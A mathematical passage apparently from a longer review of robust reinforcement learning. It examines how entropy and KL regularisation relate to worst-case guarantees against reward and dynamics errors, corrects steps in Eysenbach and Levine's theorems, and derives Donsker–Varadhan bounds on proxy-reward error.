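Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8. At alpha = 10 with a uniform reference policy, the boundary of the set is almost a straight line, and the adversary can trade a cut to one action's reward for a nearly equal increase to the other's. At low temperatures, the boundary bends into a right angle, where even a huge increase to one reward allows almost no cut to the other. The slope of the boundary at the worst case equals the ratio of the optimal policy's action probabilities.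 For the levers with rewards 2 and 1, with alpha = 1, this ratio is 0.731 to 0.269, so a further small cut to the better lever's reward requires an increase 2.72 times as large to the other's.

The guaranteed value falls as the KL set grows. The next table gives the values for the same two levers.

| alpha | Softmax probability of the better lever | Limit on a single cut (KL set) | Guaranteed value (KL set) | Guaranteed value (entropy set) |
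|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.007 | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.139 | 1.863 | 2.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 1.620 | 2.313 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 6.931 | 1.512 | 8.444 |

Brekelmans and colleagues show that the guaranteed value for the KL set always lies between the reference policy's average reward, here 1.5, and the highest reward, here 2. It approaches the average at high temperatures and the highest reward at low ones. The values in the entropy column rise with temperature, because the entropy set shrinks and the rewards in it get higher. At alpha = 10, the guaranteed value is 8.444 for levers with training rewards of 2 and 1, but the guarantee holds only if the true rewards are far higher than the training rewards.

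The KL version supports the common view that more regularisation protects against more errors. But the last row shows that the guarantee can be weak at high temperatures. In that row, the agent is close to tossing a coin, and the guarantee is hardly better than what a coin toss earns under the proxy. Eysenbach and Levine similarly warn that robustness to more reward functions is not always desirable, because the best policy against all of them may be to do nothing.

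Their appendix contains a second comparison, whose result agrees with that of Brekelmans and colleagues. It fixes a reward function that the set must contain and lets the training reward vary with the temperature. The plot and its caption show that the set then contains more reward functions at higher temperatures, although part of the accompanying text states the opposite. Varying the training reward this way has the same effect as the offset of alpha log n.

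### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, measuring from a reference policy also makes the guarantee independent of the action's units. A change of units, or any other smooth, invertible change of coordinates, multiplies the densities of pi and pi0 by the same factor at each action, so their ratio stays the same.

The designer still has to choose the reference policy, and "uniform" has no unique meaning for a continuous action. Suppose a heater accepts any voltage from 0 to 10, and its power is proportional to the square of the voltage. A reference policy that is uniform in voltage chooses less than 1 volt 10% of the time, while one that is uniform in power does so 1% of the time. At alpha = 1, the largest overestimate that the set allows for all those low settings together is 2.3 under the first policy and 4.6 under the second, even though the heater and its proxy reward are the same.

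The overestimate at a single point also has no limit, because a point has zero probability under a continuous reference policy. The set instead limits the total width of the region where the overestimate is large. For example, with alpha = 1 and a uniform reference policy on a range of length 20, an overestimate of 5 must cover a total width of less than 0.135.

Eysenbach and Levine give a worked example on the range from −10 to 10. The agent earns a task reward minus the squared distance between its action a and a desired action c. The adversary moves the desired action by d and halves the weight of the penalty. The task reward cancels, which leaves

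Delta(a) = −(a − c)² + ½(a − c − d)² = d² − ½(a − c + d)².

The exponential of this is a bell curve multiplied by exp(d²). If the curve lies well inside the range, the logarithm of its integral is d² + ½ log(2 pi), where pi is the constant 3.14. The formula in the paper has an extra term, log 20, which appears to be a mistake because the integral already covers the whole range.

A uniform reference policy on this range has density 1/20, so log 20 should in fact be subtracted. At alpha = 1 the condition becomes

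d² + ½ log(2 pi) − log 20 ≤ 0,

which allows shifts of up to about 1.44 in either direction. Without the reference policy and with a budget of zero, no shift would be allowed. The corrected limit is 0.76 at alpha = 0.2 and 0.21 at alpha = 0.01. The correction does not affect the paper's broader conclusion that the tolerated shift grows with the square root of a large budget.

A tolerance of 1.44 is less reassuring than it sounds for a robot whose target is slightly wrong, because it depends on the halved penalty. With c = 0 and d = 1.44, the proxy overrates actions near −1.44 by as much as 2.08, but it underrates the action at 10 by about 63. The robust set allows the overestimates near the target because the large underestimates at the far ends of the range offset them.

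If the target is at the centre of the range and the adversary moves it by d but leaves the penalty at full weight, the overestimate is d² − 2da, which averages d² over the range. This average is positive for any nonzero shift, so by Jensen's inequality the set contains no such shift.

The tolerance also depends on actions that the agent may never use. Widening the action range to [−100, 100] increases the tolerated shift in the original example from 1.44 to 2.09, because the reference policy spreads its probability over many more bad actions whose reward the proxy underestimates.

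### Intervals and balls of reward functions

The smaller robust set that Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, attach to the KL penalty gives each action its own interval. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions, dynamics and rewards.) Written for a general temperature, the condition is

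r~(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) − alpha log( pi(a|s)/pi0(a|s) ) for every action a.

The right side is the worst-case reward from the KL version, so the adversary does best by choosing the lower end of every interval. Both sets therefore give the same guaranteed value for any policy. Unlike the KL set, the interval set contains only reward functions that are at least as high as the worst case for every action.

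For the softmax policy on the two levers at alpha = 1, the interval set requires both true rewards to be at least 1.620. This excludes the training rewards, 2 and 1, and also the pair 1.5 and 2.2, which belongs to the KL set. In general, the interval set contains the training reward only if the policy equals the reference policy. The KL set is therefore the better choice for checking whether a particular proxy error is covered.

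*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the paper, confirms that the two approaches have the same worst-case reward. It suggests that the larger set may lead to more conservative solutions when the solver is only approximate. An exact solver would find the same policy either way, because the objective is the same.

The intervals also change with the policy. With the entropy and KL penalties, choosing an action more often lowers the bottom of its interval, which gives the agent a reason to randomise. Derman and colleagues point out that if each action had a fixed interval, some deterministic policy would be optimal. The adversary would set each reward to its lowest value regardless of what the agent did, and the agent would pick the action with the highest of these values.

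Derman and colleagues also start from sets that a designer might choose directly. One is a ball, which contains every error whose squared values, added up over the actions in a state, come to at most rho². The worst case for a policy is then

E_pi[r] − rho · sqrt( sum over a of pi(a)² )

for a single decision. The radius rho is fixed in advance, and the adversary can cut rewards without raising any others. It can lower one action's reward by rho, or all n rewards by rho divided by the square root of n. The ball therefore contains the isolated overestimates that the KL set excludes.

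This penalty also favours randomising, but only when the possible error is large enough. In the two-lever example, the rewards differ by 1, and the best policy always pulls the better lever as long as rho is at most 1. At rho = 2, the best policy pulls the better lever 69% of the time and guarantees a reward of 0.18, while always pulling that lever guarantees only 0. An agent trained with an entropy bonus does not get this guarantee, because the square-root penalty is a different objective.

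Computing such penalties can be much faster than searching explicitly for the worst case. On a 5-by-5 grid with uncertain rewards and dynamics, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with their penalty and in 54.8 seconds with a standard robust method, and both methods gave the same values. This supports the equivalence on a very small problem, but it does not show that a ball describes designers' mistakes well.

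### Covering a list of candidate rewards

Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for any list of rewards, training on log pi\* as the reward reproduces the most robust policy pi\*. Their proof is that at alpha = 1, the MaxEnt objective with this reward is −KL(pi || pi\*), which is highest when pi equals pi\*.

That line doesn't use the fact that pi\* is robust. The same substitution makes any policy optimal, even a terrible one, provided it gives every action some probability. The result therefore shows little about robustness beyond the fact that a softmax can represent any such policy. Also, if the most robust policy is deterministic, no finite training reward produces it exactly. For example, if the candidate rewards for two levers are (2, 1) and (3, 0), the best choice is always the first lever, so log pi\* is minus infinity for the second.

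The practical method does not require knowing pi\*, but it has to cover reward functions that are not on the list. Suppose the candidates are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Choosing each lever with equal probability earns 1.5 under both, and no policy can guarantee more. The best training reward that the method can find at alpha = 1 is 0.687 for each lever. It leads to the same policy, but the guaranteed value is only 1.380. The guarantee is 0.120 lower because the method also protects against the unlisted reward functions. In this example a higher temperature reduces the gap, and at alpha = 10 the guaranteed value is 1.488.

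In the five-lever test of this method, Eysenbach and Levine computed the best possible worst-case reward with fictitious play, a procedure in which two players repeatedly respond to each other's past choices. The method itself alternated between finding the best training reward for the current policy and finding the softmax policy for that reward.

The scores, 91% for the method against 60% and 56% for the two simpler rules, depend partly on the constants the researchers added to normally distributed rewards to make them all positive. Larger constants would have moved every score closer to 100%. The ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps, but it comes from only ten small problems with a single decision each. The researchers could also write down every candidate reward in full, which a designer who is unsure what the reward should be may not be able to do.

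## What the theorem on changed dynamics proves

Changed dynamics also change which states the agent visits, so the duality behind the reward theorem no longer applies directly. Eysenbach and Levine convert the change in dynamics into a change in reward and then use the duality as before. As a result, their Theorem 4.2 gives a lower bound, where the reward theorem gives an equality, and the agent has to train on a different reward function from the one it is meant to maximize.

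### The statement and its assumptions

Write J(pi; p, r) for the MaxEnt objective of a policy pi under dynamics p and reward r, at alpha = 1. The theorem assumes episodes of fixed length T and a reward that is positive for every state and action. It defines the *pessimistic reward*

r_bar(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(p(·|s,a)),

whose second term is the entropy of the next state. This entropy has to be finite. The theorem then asserts that some positive budget epsilon exists for which

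min over p~ in P(pi) of J(pi; p~, r) ≥ exp( J(pi; p, r_bar) + log T ).

The set P(pi) contains the dynamics p~ that satisfy

E[ sum_t log( sum over a and s' of p(s'|s_t,a) / p~(s'|s_t,a) ) ] ≤ epsilon,

where the expectation runs over the states that the policy visits under the training dynamics. For continuous states and actions, integrals replace the inner sums. The ratio p/p~ is high for a next state that has become much rarer than in training, and infinite for one that has become impossible.

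As in the reward theorem, the budget covers the whole episode, so changes in states that the policy never visits in training don't count toward it. Eysenbach and Levine again define a smaller set that limits the measured change in every state to epsilon/T.

Training on the pessimistic reward can lead to a very different policy from training on r. Multiplying every reward by ten adds the same constant to r_bar everywhere, so the best policy stays the same, whereas under the ordinary MaxEnt objective it can change. Adding a constant to every reward does change the policy, because the logarithms of 2 and 1 differ by 0.69 but those of 12 and 11 differ by only 0.09. A designer whose rewards are sometimes negative must add a constant before using the theorem, and the choice of constant affects what the agent learns.

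The factor 1/T matters more. If the agent's actions don't influence the next state, training on (1/T) log r at temperature 1 gives the same policy as training on log r at temperature T. An agent choosing between rewards of 2 and 1 on each of 100 steps would then pick the better action only 50.2% of the time. The entropy of the dynamics can also outweigh the task reward. One transition with two equally likely outcomes adds 0.693 to the objective, as much as doubling the reward on every step of the episode. In one passage, the paper gives the reward as log r without the factor 1/T, which would make the policy much less random, but the proof doesn't work without it.

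### How the proof turns dynamics into rewards

Let R be the total reward of an episode. The proof begins with the expected value of R under the changed dynamics and uses *importance weights* to rewrite it as an average over training episodes:

E_p~[R] = E_p[ R · product over t of p~(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) / p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ].

If an event occurs in 10% of training episodes and 30% of episodes after the change, each training episode in which it occurs counts three times.

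The next step takes logarithms and applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This gives

log E_p~[R] ≥ E_p[log R] − E_p[ sum_t log( p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) / p~(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ) ].

The last term is the KL divergence of the training dynamics from the changed dynamics, summed over the steps of the episode. The change in dynamics now has the same form as subtracting log(p/p~) from the reward for each transition.

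Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 if it gets through a doorway and 1 if it gets stuck. In training it gets through 90% of the time, for an expected reward of 9.1. After the floor surface changes, it gets through only 70% of the time, and its expected reward drops to 7.3. The KL divergence is 0.116 nats, so the bound guarantees an expected reward of at least 10^0.9 · exp(−0.116), or 7.07, which is only slightly below the actual 7.3.

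A second use of Jensen's inequality splits the logarithm of the total into separate steps:

log R ≥ log T + (1/T) sum_t log r(s_t,a_t).

This replaces the average of the rewards with their geometric average, which can be far lower. If an agent receives 1 on the first of two steps and 100 on the second, the total is 101 but the bound is 20. If it receives 0.001 on each of 99 steps and then 100 for reaching a goal, the total is about 100 but the bound is 0.11. The guarantee is therefore nearly useless for tasks that give almost all their reward at the end, even when the dynamics stay the same.

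The last step of the proof applies the log-sum-exp duality from the reward theorem, with log(p/p~) as the overestimate Delta and the pair of action and next state in place of the action. After the proof replaces the budget with a penalty of weight one, the adversary's best attack leaves exactly the entropy of that pair, which is H(pi) plus the expected entropy of the next state. The pessimistic reward therefore includes the entropy of the dynamics.

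The proof drops the requirement that the changed probabilities add up to one. The justification given is that adding a constant for each state and action can always restore the requirement. But this constant varies between actions, so one can't simply move it outside a sum over actions. This gap doesn't invalidate a lower bound, because an adversary with fewer restrictions can do at least as much damage.

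### The missing budget

The step that replaces the constraint with a penalty omits the −epsilon term, as in Theorem 4.1. Here the omission makes the published inequality false, as a small calculation (not Eysenbach and Levine's) shows.

The theorem's inequality fails for an episode of one step with one possible next state, two actions that both have a reward of 1, and a policy that picks each action half the time. The adversary can't change anything, because the agent always ends up in the same state. The left side of the inequality is the reward plus the policy's entropy, 1 + 0.693 = 1.693. The pessimistic reward is log 1 + 0 = 0 for both actions, so J(pi; p, r_bar) is 0.693 and the right side is exp(0.693) = 2. The theorem would require 1.693 to be at least 2.

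No choice of epsilon avoids the problem. The quantity that epsilon bounds is log 2, or 0.693, even for the training dynamics themselves. If epsilon is smaller than that, the set is empty and the inequality holds vacuously. If it is larger, the two sides are still 1.693 and 2. The gap grows quickly with episode length. After ten such steps the left side is 16.9 and the right side is 10,240, although no policy can collect a reward of more than 10. The conference page for Eysenbach and Levine's paper shows no erratum.

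Subtracting epsilon inside the exponential repairs the bound:

min over p~ in P(pi) of E_p~[R] ≥ exp( J(pi; p, r_bar) + log T − epsilon ).

In the one-step example with a budget of 0.693, the right side is now exp(0) = 1, which is exactly the reward the agent receives. The repaired bound applies to expected reward alone, the quantity the proof starts from. For discrete actions, it also holds with the policy's entropy added to the left side, because that entropy is never negative.

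### Why a large budget is not good news

Eysenbach and Levine recognised that a theorem promising "some epsilon" could be empty if epsilon were tiny. Their Lemma 4.3 addresses this concern. It assumes that the state space is discrete, or at least that the entropy of the changed dynamics isn't negative, and shows that

epsilon ≥ E[ sum_t H(pi(·|s_t)) ].

For a policy that chooses evenly among four actions on each of 100 steps, epsilon is therefore at least 138.6 nats. The lemma appears to show that more random policies have larger robust sets.

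But in the repaired bound, every extra nat of budget lowers the logarithm of the guaranteed reward by one, which divides the reward itself by e (about 2.718). The policy's entropy adds to J(pi; p, r_bar), but the lemma requires a budget at least as large as that entropy, which cancels the gain. The lemma shows that the set is not trivially small, but not that the agent earns a useful reward on it.

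The duality identity gives a stronger version of this result. For any changed dynamics p~, the cost at a single state is at least

H(pi) + E_pi[ H(p) ] + E_pi[ KL(p || p~) ].

A budget large enough to include p~ in the set therefore cancels all the policy and dynamics entropy in the pessimistic reward and also subtracts the KL divergence.

In the one-step example, a policy that always picks the first action earns a reward of 1, as the random policy does, and no change in the dynamics can affect either reward. With the same budget of 0.693, the repaired bound guarantees the random policy a reward of 1 but the deterministic policy only 0.5. The entropy term makes the bound looser for the deterministic policy, so an agent that maximises such a bound may become more random without becoming more robust.

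Derman and colleagues had already criticized the theorem for other reasons, describing its duality as weak and limited to specific sets. They also object that the analysis treats errors in the reward and the dynamics separately, so it doesn't show how well the policy would perform if an adversary controlled both.

### A bound that any policy gets

One can stop the proof before it reaches the duality. The importance weights and the two uses of Jensen's inequality already give

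E_p~[R] ≥ T · exp( (1/T) E_p[ sum_t log r(s_t,a_t) ] ) · exp( −E_p[ sum_t KL(p(·|s_t,a_t) || p~(·|s_t,a_t)) ] ).

This bound holds for every policy, including a deterministic one trained with no entropy bonus, and it does not depend directly on how random the actions are. By the budget argument, it is also at least as high as the bound in the repaired version of Theorem 4.2 for every p~ in the theorem's set.

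The guaranteed reward falls exponentially with the summed divergence. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over 100 steps, which divides the guarantee by e, or about 2.7. When the next state has Gaussian noise, 0.01 nats corresponds to shifting its mean by 0.14 standard deviations. The same error over 1,000 steps would divide the guarantee by about 22,000. The agent may do much better in practice, since the bound also covers errors that always push the agent in the worst direction.

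A designer could improve this guarantee by steering the agent away from states where the simulator is unreliable. If a driving simulator models dry roads well and ice badly, a policy that avoids icy roads accumulates less divergence. An entropy bonus might have the opposite effect, because random actions can take the agent to more badly modelled states.

Random policies could still be more robust in practice. If a building has two corridors and one of them might be blocked, an agent that always takes the left corridor fails completely in the worst case, while one that tosses a coin gets through half the time. Examples like this led roboticists to expect MaxEnt policies to be robust. But when a corridor is blocked, a transition that was certain in training becomes impossible. The theorem's measure and this KL divergence are then both infinite, so neither bound covers this case.

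### Model errors that the set leaves out

Eysenbach and Levine work through an example with states and actions between −10 and 10. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to 1.41 and shifts the mean by b. If the expected next state is near the middle of the range for every action, the divergence per step is ½b² + 4.61. The constant in the paper is 1.04 too high because of an arithmetic error.

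The table compares this cost with the KL divergence for four versions of the dynamics. All the figures are new calculations that use the same assumption about the expected next state.

| Changed dynamics | KL divergence per step | Cost per step in Theorem 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.99 |
| Standard deviation 1.41 | 0.10 | 4.61 |
| Standard deviation 1.41, mean shifted by 1 | 0.35 | 5.11 |
| Standard deviation 1, mean shifted by 1 | 0.50 | 13.50 |

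Unchanged dynamics use more of the budget than noisier ones. With a budget of 5 nats per step, the state-by-state set would contain the noisier dynamics in the second row but not the training dynamics. The proof, however, assumes that the training dynamics fit within any positive budget.

A budget that does include the training environment gives a poor guarantee. Even a uniformly random policy has only 4.41 nats of entropy per step, counting the entropy of the next state, while the penalty is 5.99. So when the environment hasn't changed, the repaired bound is 1.58 nats per step lower than the KL bound. After ten steps, it is lower by a factor of about seven million.

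The shift in the last row is a more serious problem for robotics, because a wrong mass or friction coefficient often changes where an object ends up without making its motion noisier. The theorem's measure of this change is 13.5 nats per step on the bounded range and infinite on an unbounded range, however small the shift. Eysenbach and Levine point out in an appendix that the adversary must choose dynamics with higher variance than those in training. They also note that the measure depends on the size of the region where the adversary makes its changes.

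Deterministic simulators with continuous states are also a problem, because the entropy of the next state is minus infinity, and so is the pessimistic reward for every action. When states are discrete, the entropy is zero and the theorem applies, but the original next state must remain possible. For example, the adversary may make the agent slip sometimes, but not every time.

The paper suggests covering errors in the reward and the dynamics together by adding the reward to what the agent observes, so that a change in the reward function becomes a change in the dynamics. This works only if the reward is noisy. If each state and action has one fixed reward, changing it makes the old value impossible, and the penalty is again infinite.

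Eysenbach and Levine list two limitations. First, their robust set differs from the KL and H-infinity sets that earlier work used, and MaxEnt RL may not be robust over those more common sets. (H-infinity control limits the effect of the worst disturbance on a system.) Second, the pessimistic reward includes the entropy of the dynamics, which is hard to estimate unless it is the same in every state.

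### Exponential utility and an adversary who changes the dynamics

Some other objectives do match a worst case over dynamics exactly. The best known replaces the expected reward with an exponential average that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Let V be the value of the outcome, and suppose an adversary can replace the training probabilities p with any others, q, at a price of lambda per nat of KL divergence. Then

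min over q of { E_q[V] + lambda KL(q || p) } = −lambda log E_p[ exp(−V/lambda) ].

The adversary's best choice is to make q proportional to p · exp(−V/lambda), which makes bad outcomes more likely. The reward theorem uses the same duality, but applies it to the choice among actions instead of the outcomes of an action.

*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proved this equivalence for sequential decisions. Minimising the expected exponential of the total cost is the same problem as minimising the worst-case expected cost with a KL penalty on changes to the model. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) traces the exponential criterion to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later used the duality to study decision-makers who distrust their models.

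The delivery robot earns 10 with a probability of 90% and 1 otherwise. With lambda = 5, the adversary raises the chance of getting stuck from 10% to 40%, which lowers the expected reward from 9.10 to 6.38. Adding the penalty of 5 times 0.315 nats, or 1.57, gives 7.96, the same number as the formula on the right. So for any probabilities q, the robot's expected reward is at least 7.96 − 5 KL(q || p). If the chance of getting through drops to 70%, this lower bound is 7.19, and the actual expected reward is 7.30.

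Suppose the robot also has a second route that earns 8.5 with certainty. An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the doorway. An agent with exponential utility and lambda = 5 chooses the certain route because it values the doorway at 7.96, but it would switch to the doorway if lambda were above roughly 8.1. A MaxEnt agent at alpha = 1 takes the doorway 65% of the time. Its choice depends only on the average rewards, 9.1 and 8.5, so it would take the doorway just as often if the doorway gave a reward of 9.1 every time.

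Exponential utility needs no random actions. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, apply the penalty at every step of a discounted problem and show that the optimal value satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − gamma · lambda · log E_p[ exp(−V(s')/lambda) ] }.

They prove that some deterministic policy achieves this maximum. Their equivalence covers a class of penalties on changed dynamics that includes the KL penalty, and the penalty doesn't depend on the policy. They also developed a learning algorithm for the KL case that works from recorded data without first estimating the transition probabilities. For an undiscounted episode and a deterministic policy, repeating the one-step formula gives the exponential utility of the total reward, but with discounting the two criteria differ.

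A designer can also set a fixed limit on the adversary's KL divergence instead of penalizing it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) analyses a transition with two outcomes, where the adversary raises the probability of the bad one until it reaches the limit. A limit of 0.1 nats lets it raise the delivery robot's chance of getting stuck from 10% to 25.7%, which reduces the expected reward to 7.69. Once the limit reaches log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, the adversary can make the robot get stuck every time.

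The divergence for this adversary is KL(q || p), which takes the distributions in the opposite order from KL(p || p~) in the earlier bound. The order determines which errors each guarantee covers. If the robot gets stuck every time, KL(q || p) is finite, but KL(p || p~) is infinite because success has become impossible. If the robot instead breaks down 5% of the time, which never happened in training, and otherwise works as before, KL(q || p) is infinite, while KL(p || p~) is only 0.051 nats and the earlier bound falls by 5%.

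### Regularising the value function

Derman and colleagues extend their penalties from changed rewards to changed dynamics. The penalty must then depend on the value function as well as the policy, because an error in the dynamics affects the return only through the values of the states it leads to.

In their simplest case, the adversary can change the transition probabilities in each state by any amount within a ball of radius rho. The penalty in state s is then

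gamma · rho · ||v|| · ||pi(·|s)||,

where gamma is the discount factor, v lists the values of all the states, and ||x|| is the square root of the sum of squares. A separate penalty of the kind described for reward balls covers errors in the reward, so the method can handle both kinds of error at once.

In an environment with two states worth 10 and 1, with gamma = 0.9 and rho = 0.05, a deterministic policy incurs a penalty of 0.45, and a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability incurs a penalty of 0.32. If all the values were ten times as large, both penalties would be too. An entropy bonus would not change, because it doesn't depend on the value of the next state.

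The formula gives a larger penalty than necessary because the ball includes changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to one. If both states were worth 10, no change in the transition probabilities could matter, but the deterministic policy's penalty would rise to 0.64. Restricting the adversary to changes that keep the sum at one would reduce the penalty to 0.29 for values of 10 and 1, and to zero for equal values.

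The method's convergence proof also requires the radius rho to be small. With the squared norm used here, rho can be at most (1 − gamma) / (gamma · sqrt(n)) for n states, and a further condition may lower this limit. The formula gives 0.022 for 25 states and gamma = 0.9, and 0.0001 for 10,000 states and gamma = 0.99.

Random actions help against this adversary because a single ball limits its changes to the dynamics of all the actions in a state. The more it changes the outcomes of one action, the less it can change those of the others, so an agent that spreads its choices loses less. Derman and colleagues note that if each action has its own set of possible dynamics, some deterministic policy is optimal again. Whether randomising protects an agent from errors in its model therefore depends on whether the errors for different actions share one limit.

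## From the robust set to a bound on proxy error

The reward guarantee of Brekelmans and colleagues covers only true reward functions inside the robust set, so it doesn't apply when the proxy overrates one action and is right about all the others. A more general inequality gives a lower bound on the policy's true value for any error, with one extra term that depends on the error.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

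The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, named after two mathematicians, limits how much the average of a function can rise when one probability distribution replaces another. If the function is the overestimate Delta and the distributions are the policies pi0 and pi, it reads

E_pi[Delta] ≤ alpha KL(pi || pi0) + alpha log E_pi0[ exp(Delta/alpha) ].

*TeamTR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models that work in teams, contains a short proof. Multiply each probability pi0(a) by exp(Delta(a)/alpha) and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The KL divergence of pi from this new distribution is

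KL(pi || pi0) − E_pi[Delta]/alpha + log E_pi0[ exp(Delta/alpha) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality. This is the same duality as in the reward theorem, except that Delta is now the proxy's actual error rather than the adversary's worst-case choice.

The true reward is r − Delta, so for a single decision

E_pi[r − Delta] ≥ E_pi[r] − alpha KL(pi || pi0) − alpha log E_pi0[ exp(Delta/alpha) ].

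The left side is the policy's true value. The first two terms on the right make up the regularised value, which the designer can measure in training. The last term, the *error term*, depends on the error, the temperature and the reference policy, but not on the trained policy. It lies between the average of Delta under the reference policy and the largest Delta, approaching the average at high temperatures and the largest at low ones.

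The error term is zero or negative exactly when the average of exp(Delta/alpha) is at most 1, which is the condition for being in the robust set. A designer can therefore drop the term inside the set and recover the earlier guarantee, but outside the set the guarantee is lower by the size of the term.

The two levers have proxy rewards of 2 and 1. With alpha = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the softmax policy has a regularised value of 1.620. If the first lever's true reward is 1, the proxy overrates it by 1, the error term is 0.620, and the bound is 1.000. The agent earns exactly this amount, since both levers then have a true reward of 1. If the first lever's true reward is 0.5, the error term is 1.008 and the bound is 0.612, slightly below the agent's expected true reward of 0.634. For the softmax policy, the bound is exact whenever all actions have the same true reward, so that every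 difference in the proxy reward is an error.

Because the error term is the same for all policies, the policy with the highest regularised value also has the highest guaranteed true value. This is a reason to train with a KL penalty even when the true reward is outside the robust set, though the guaranteed value may then be very low.

The bound extends to longer episodes if we treat a whole episode as a single choice. The dynamics are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio of episode probabilities. The KL divergence between the two distributions over episodes is therefore the expected sum of the policies' divergences at each step. Delta becomes the total overestimate over an episode, and the error term averages over the episodes that the reference policy produces.

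### Comparison with any other policy

A lower bound on reward tells a designer little without something to compare it with. Let pi\* be the policy with the highest regularised value and pi' any other policy, such as a careful human's behaviour or the best policy for the true reward. By definition,

E_pi\*[r] − alpha KL(pi\* || pi0) ≥ E_pi'[r] − alpha KL(pi' || pi0).

Write the proxy reward of pi' as its true reward plus its overestimate, and substitute this into the bound:

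E_pi\*[r − Delta] ≥ E_pi'[r − Delta] − alpha KL(pi' || pi0) + E_pi'[Delta] − alpha log E_pi0[ exp(Delta/alpha) ].

The trained policy can therefore fall short of pi' for three reasons. First, pi' may be far from the reference policy, so the penalty discourages the agent from imitating it. Second, the proxy may underrate pi', which makes E_pi'[Delta] negative. Third, the error term may be large, which happens when the proxy greatly overrates something the reference policy occasionally does. An error that is the same for every action cancels out, because it adds equally to the last two terms.

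When pi' = pi0, the divergence is zero, and the comparison shows how much worse the trained policy can be than the reference policy. The last two terms then add up to zero or less by Jensen's inequality. Unless the error is constant, the bound does not rule out that training on the proxy makes the agent worse than it was at the start. At very high temperatures this possible loss disappears, but the agent then barely departs from the reference policy.

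### Errors with thin tails

To turn the comparison into a number, one needs an assumption about how often large errors occur. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses a standard one. A quantity X is *sub-Gaussian* with scale sigma if, for every number lambda,

log E[ exp( lambda (X − E[X]) ) ] ≤ lambda² sigma² / 2.

Large deviations are then no more common than for a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. If Delta is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with an average of zero, setting lambda to 1/alpha shows that the error term is at most sigma²/(2 alpha). Assume also that Delta averages zero under pi', and write K for KL(pi' || pi0). The trained policy then falls short of pi' by at most

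alpha K + sigma²/(2 alpha).

A higher temperature increases the first part and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at alpha = sigma / sqrt(2K), and this minimum total is sigma * sqrt(2K).

For example, suppose sigma is 1 and pi' draws at random from the best thousandth of what the reference policy does. Then K is log 1000, or about 6.91 nats.

| alpha | Loss from the penalty | Loss from the error term | Total |
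|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 50.00 | 50.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 2.50 | 3.88 |
| 0.269 (best) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 0.50 | 7.41 |
| 10 | 69.08 | 0.05 | 69.13 |

Setting the temperature to half or twice its best value raises the total by only 25%, but a very low or very high temperature makes the guarantee nearly useless.

Whether a loss of 3.72 is acceptable depends on how much better pi' is than the reference policy. Mroueh applies the same inequality to the reward itself and finds that, if the reward is sub-Gaussian with scale sigma, no policy's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by more than sigma times sqrt(2 KL). Better training algorithms can't change this limit, which depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the limit to show that the regularised value is at most the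 reference policy's average reward plus sigma²/(2 alpha).

The possible gain and the possible loss therefore grow at the same rate. Under these assumptions, the comparison can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy only if the true reward varies more than the error. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 1. Then pi', which draws from the best thousandth, gains 3.37. The trained policy can lose up to 3.72 relative to pi', so it could end up 0.35 below the reference policy. With a standard deviation of 2, pi' gains 6.73, and the trained policy is guaranteed to gain at least 3.02.

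These guarantees are conservative. If the error were normally distributed and independent of the true reward, the agent in the first case would gain 3.72 instead of losing 0.35. But the bound must also hold for less favorable errors, including those of proxies that overrate exactly the worst actions.

One way to justify the sub-Gaussian assumption is to bound the error. *TeamTR* shows that if Delta averages zero under the reference policy and never exceeds A in absolute value, its average under another policy is at most A times sqrt(2 KL), which is the same formula with A in place of sigma. Mroueh considers such bounds unrealistic for the reward models used with language models, because their design does not bound the score.

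Using the variance of the error can also tighten the bound if the trained policy stays close to the reference policy. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026), which applies the inequality to changed dynamics, replaces the sub-Gaussian condition with one that uses both the variance and the range. For an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a magnitude of at most 1, this version bounds the average overestimate at 0.14 when the divergence is 0.1 nats, compared with 0.45 from the range alone. At 6.91 nats, the range alone gives the tighter bound, 3.72 compared with 7.28.

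### A rare exploit

Designers often worry less about many small errors than about one large one. Suppose the reference policy takes some harmful or worthless action, an exploit, with probability q, and the proxy overrates this action by Delta and is right about everything else. The error term is then

alpha log( 1 + q (exp(Delta/alpha) − 1) ).

The next table uses q = one in a million and alpha = 1. The second column assumes the exploit is truly worth as much as any other action. The last column drops this assumption and gives the most the trained policy can lose relative to the reference policy when all other actions are equally good.

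| Overestimate | Trained policy's probability of the exploit | Error term | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
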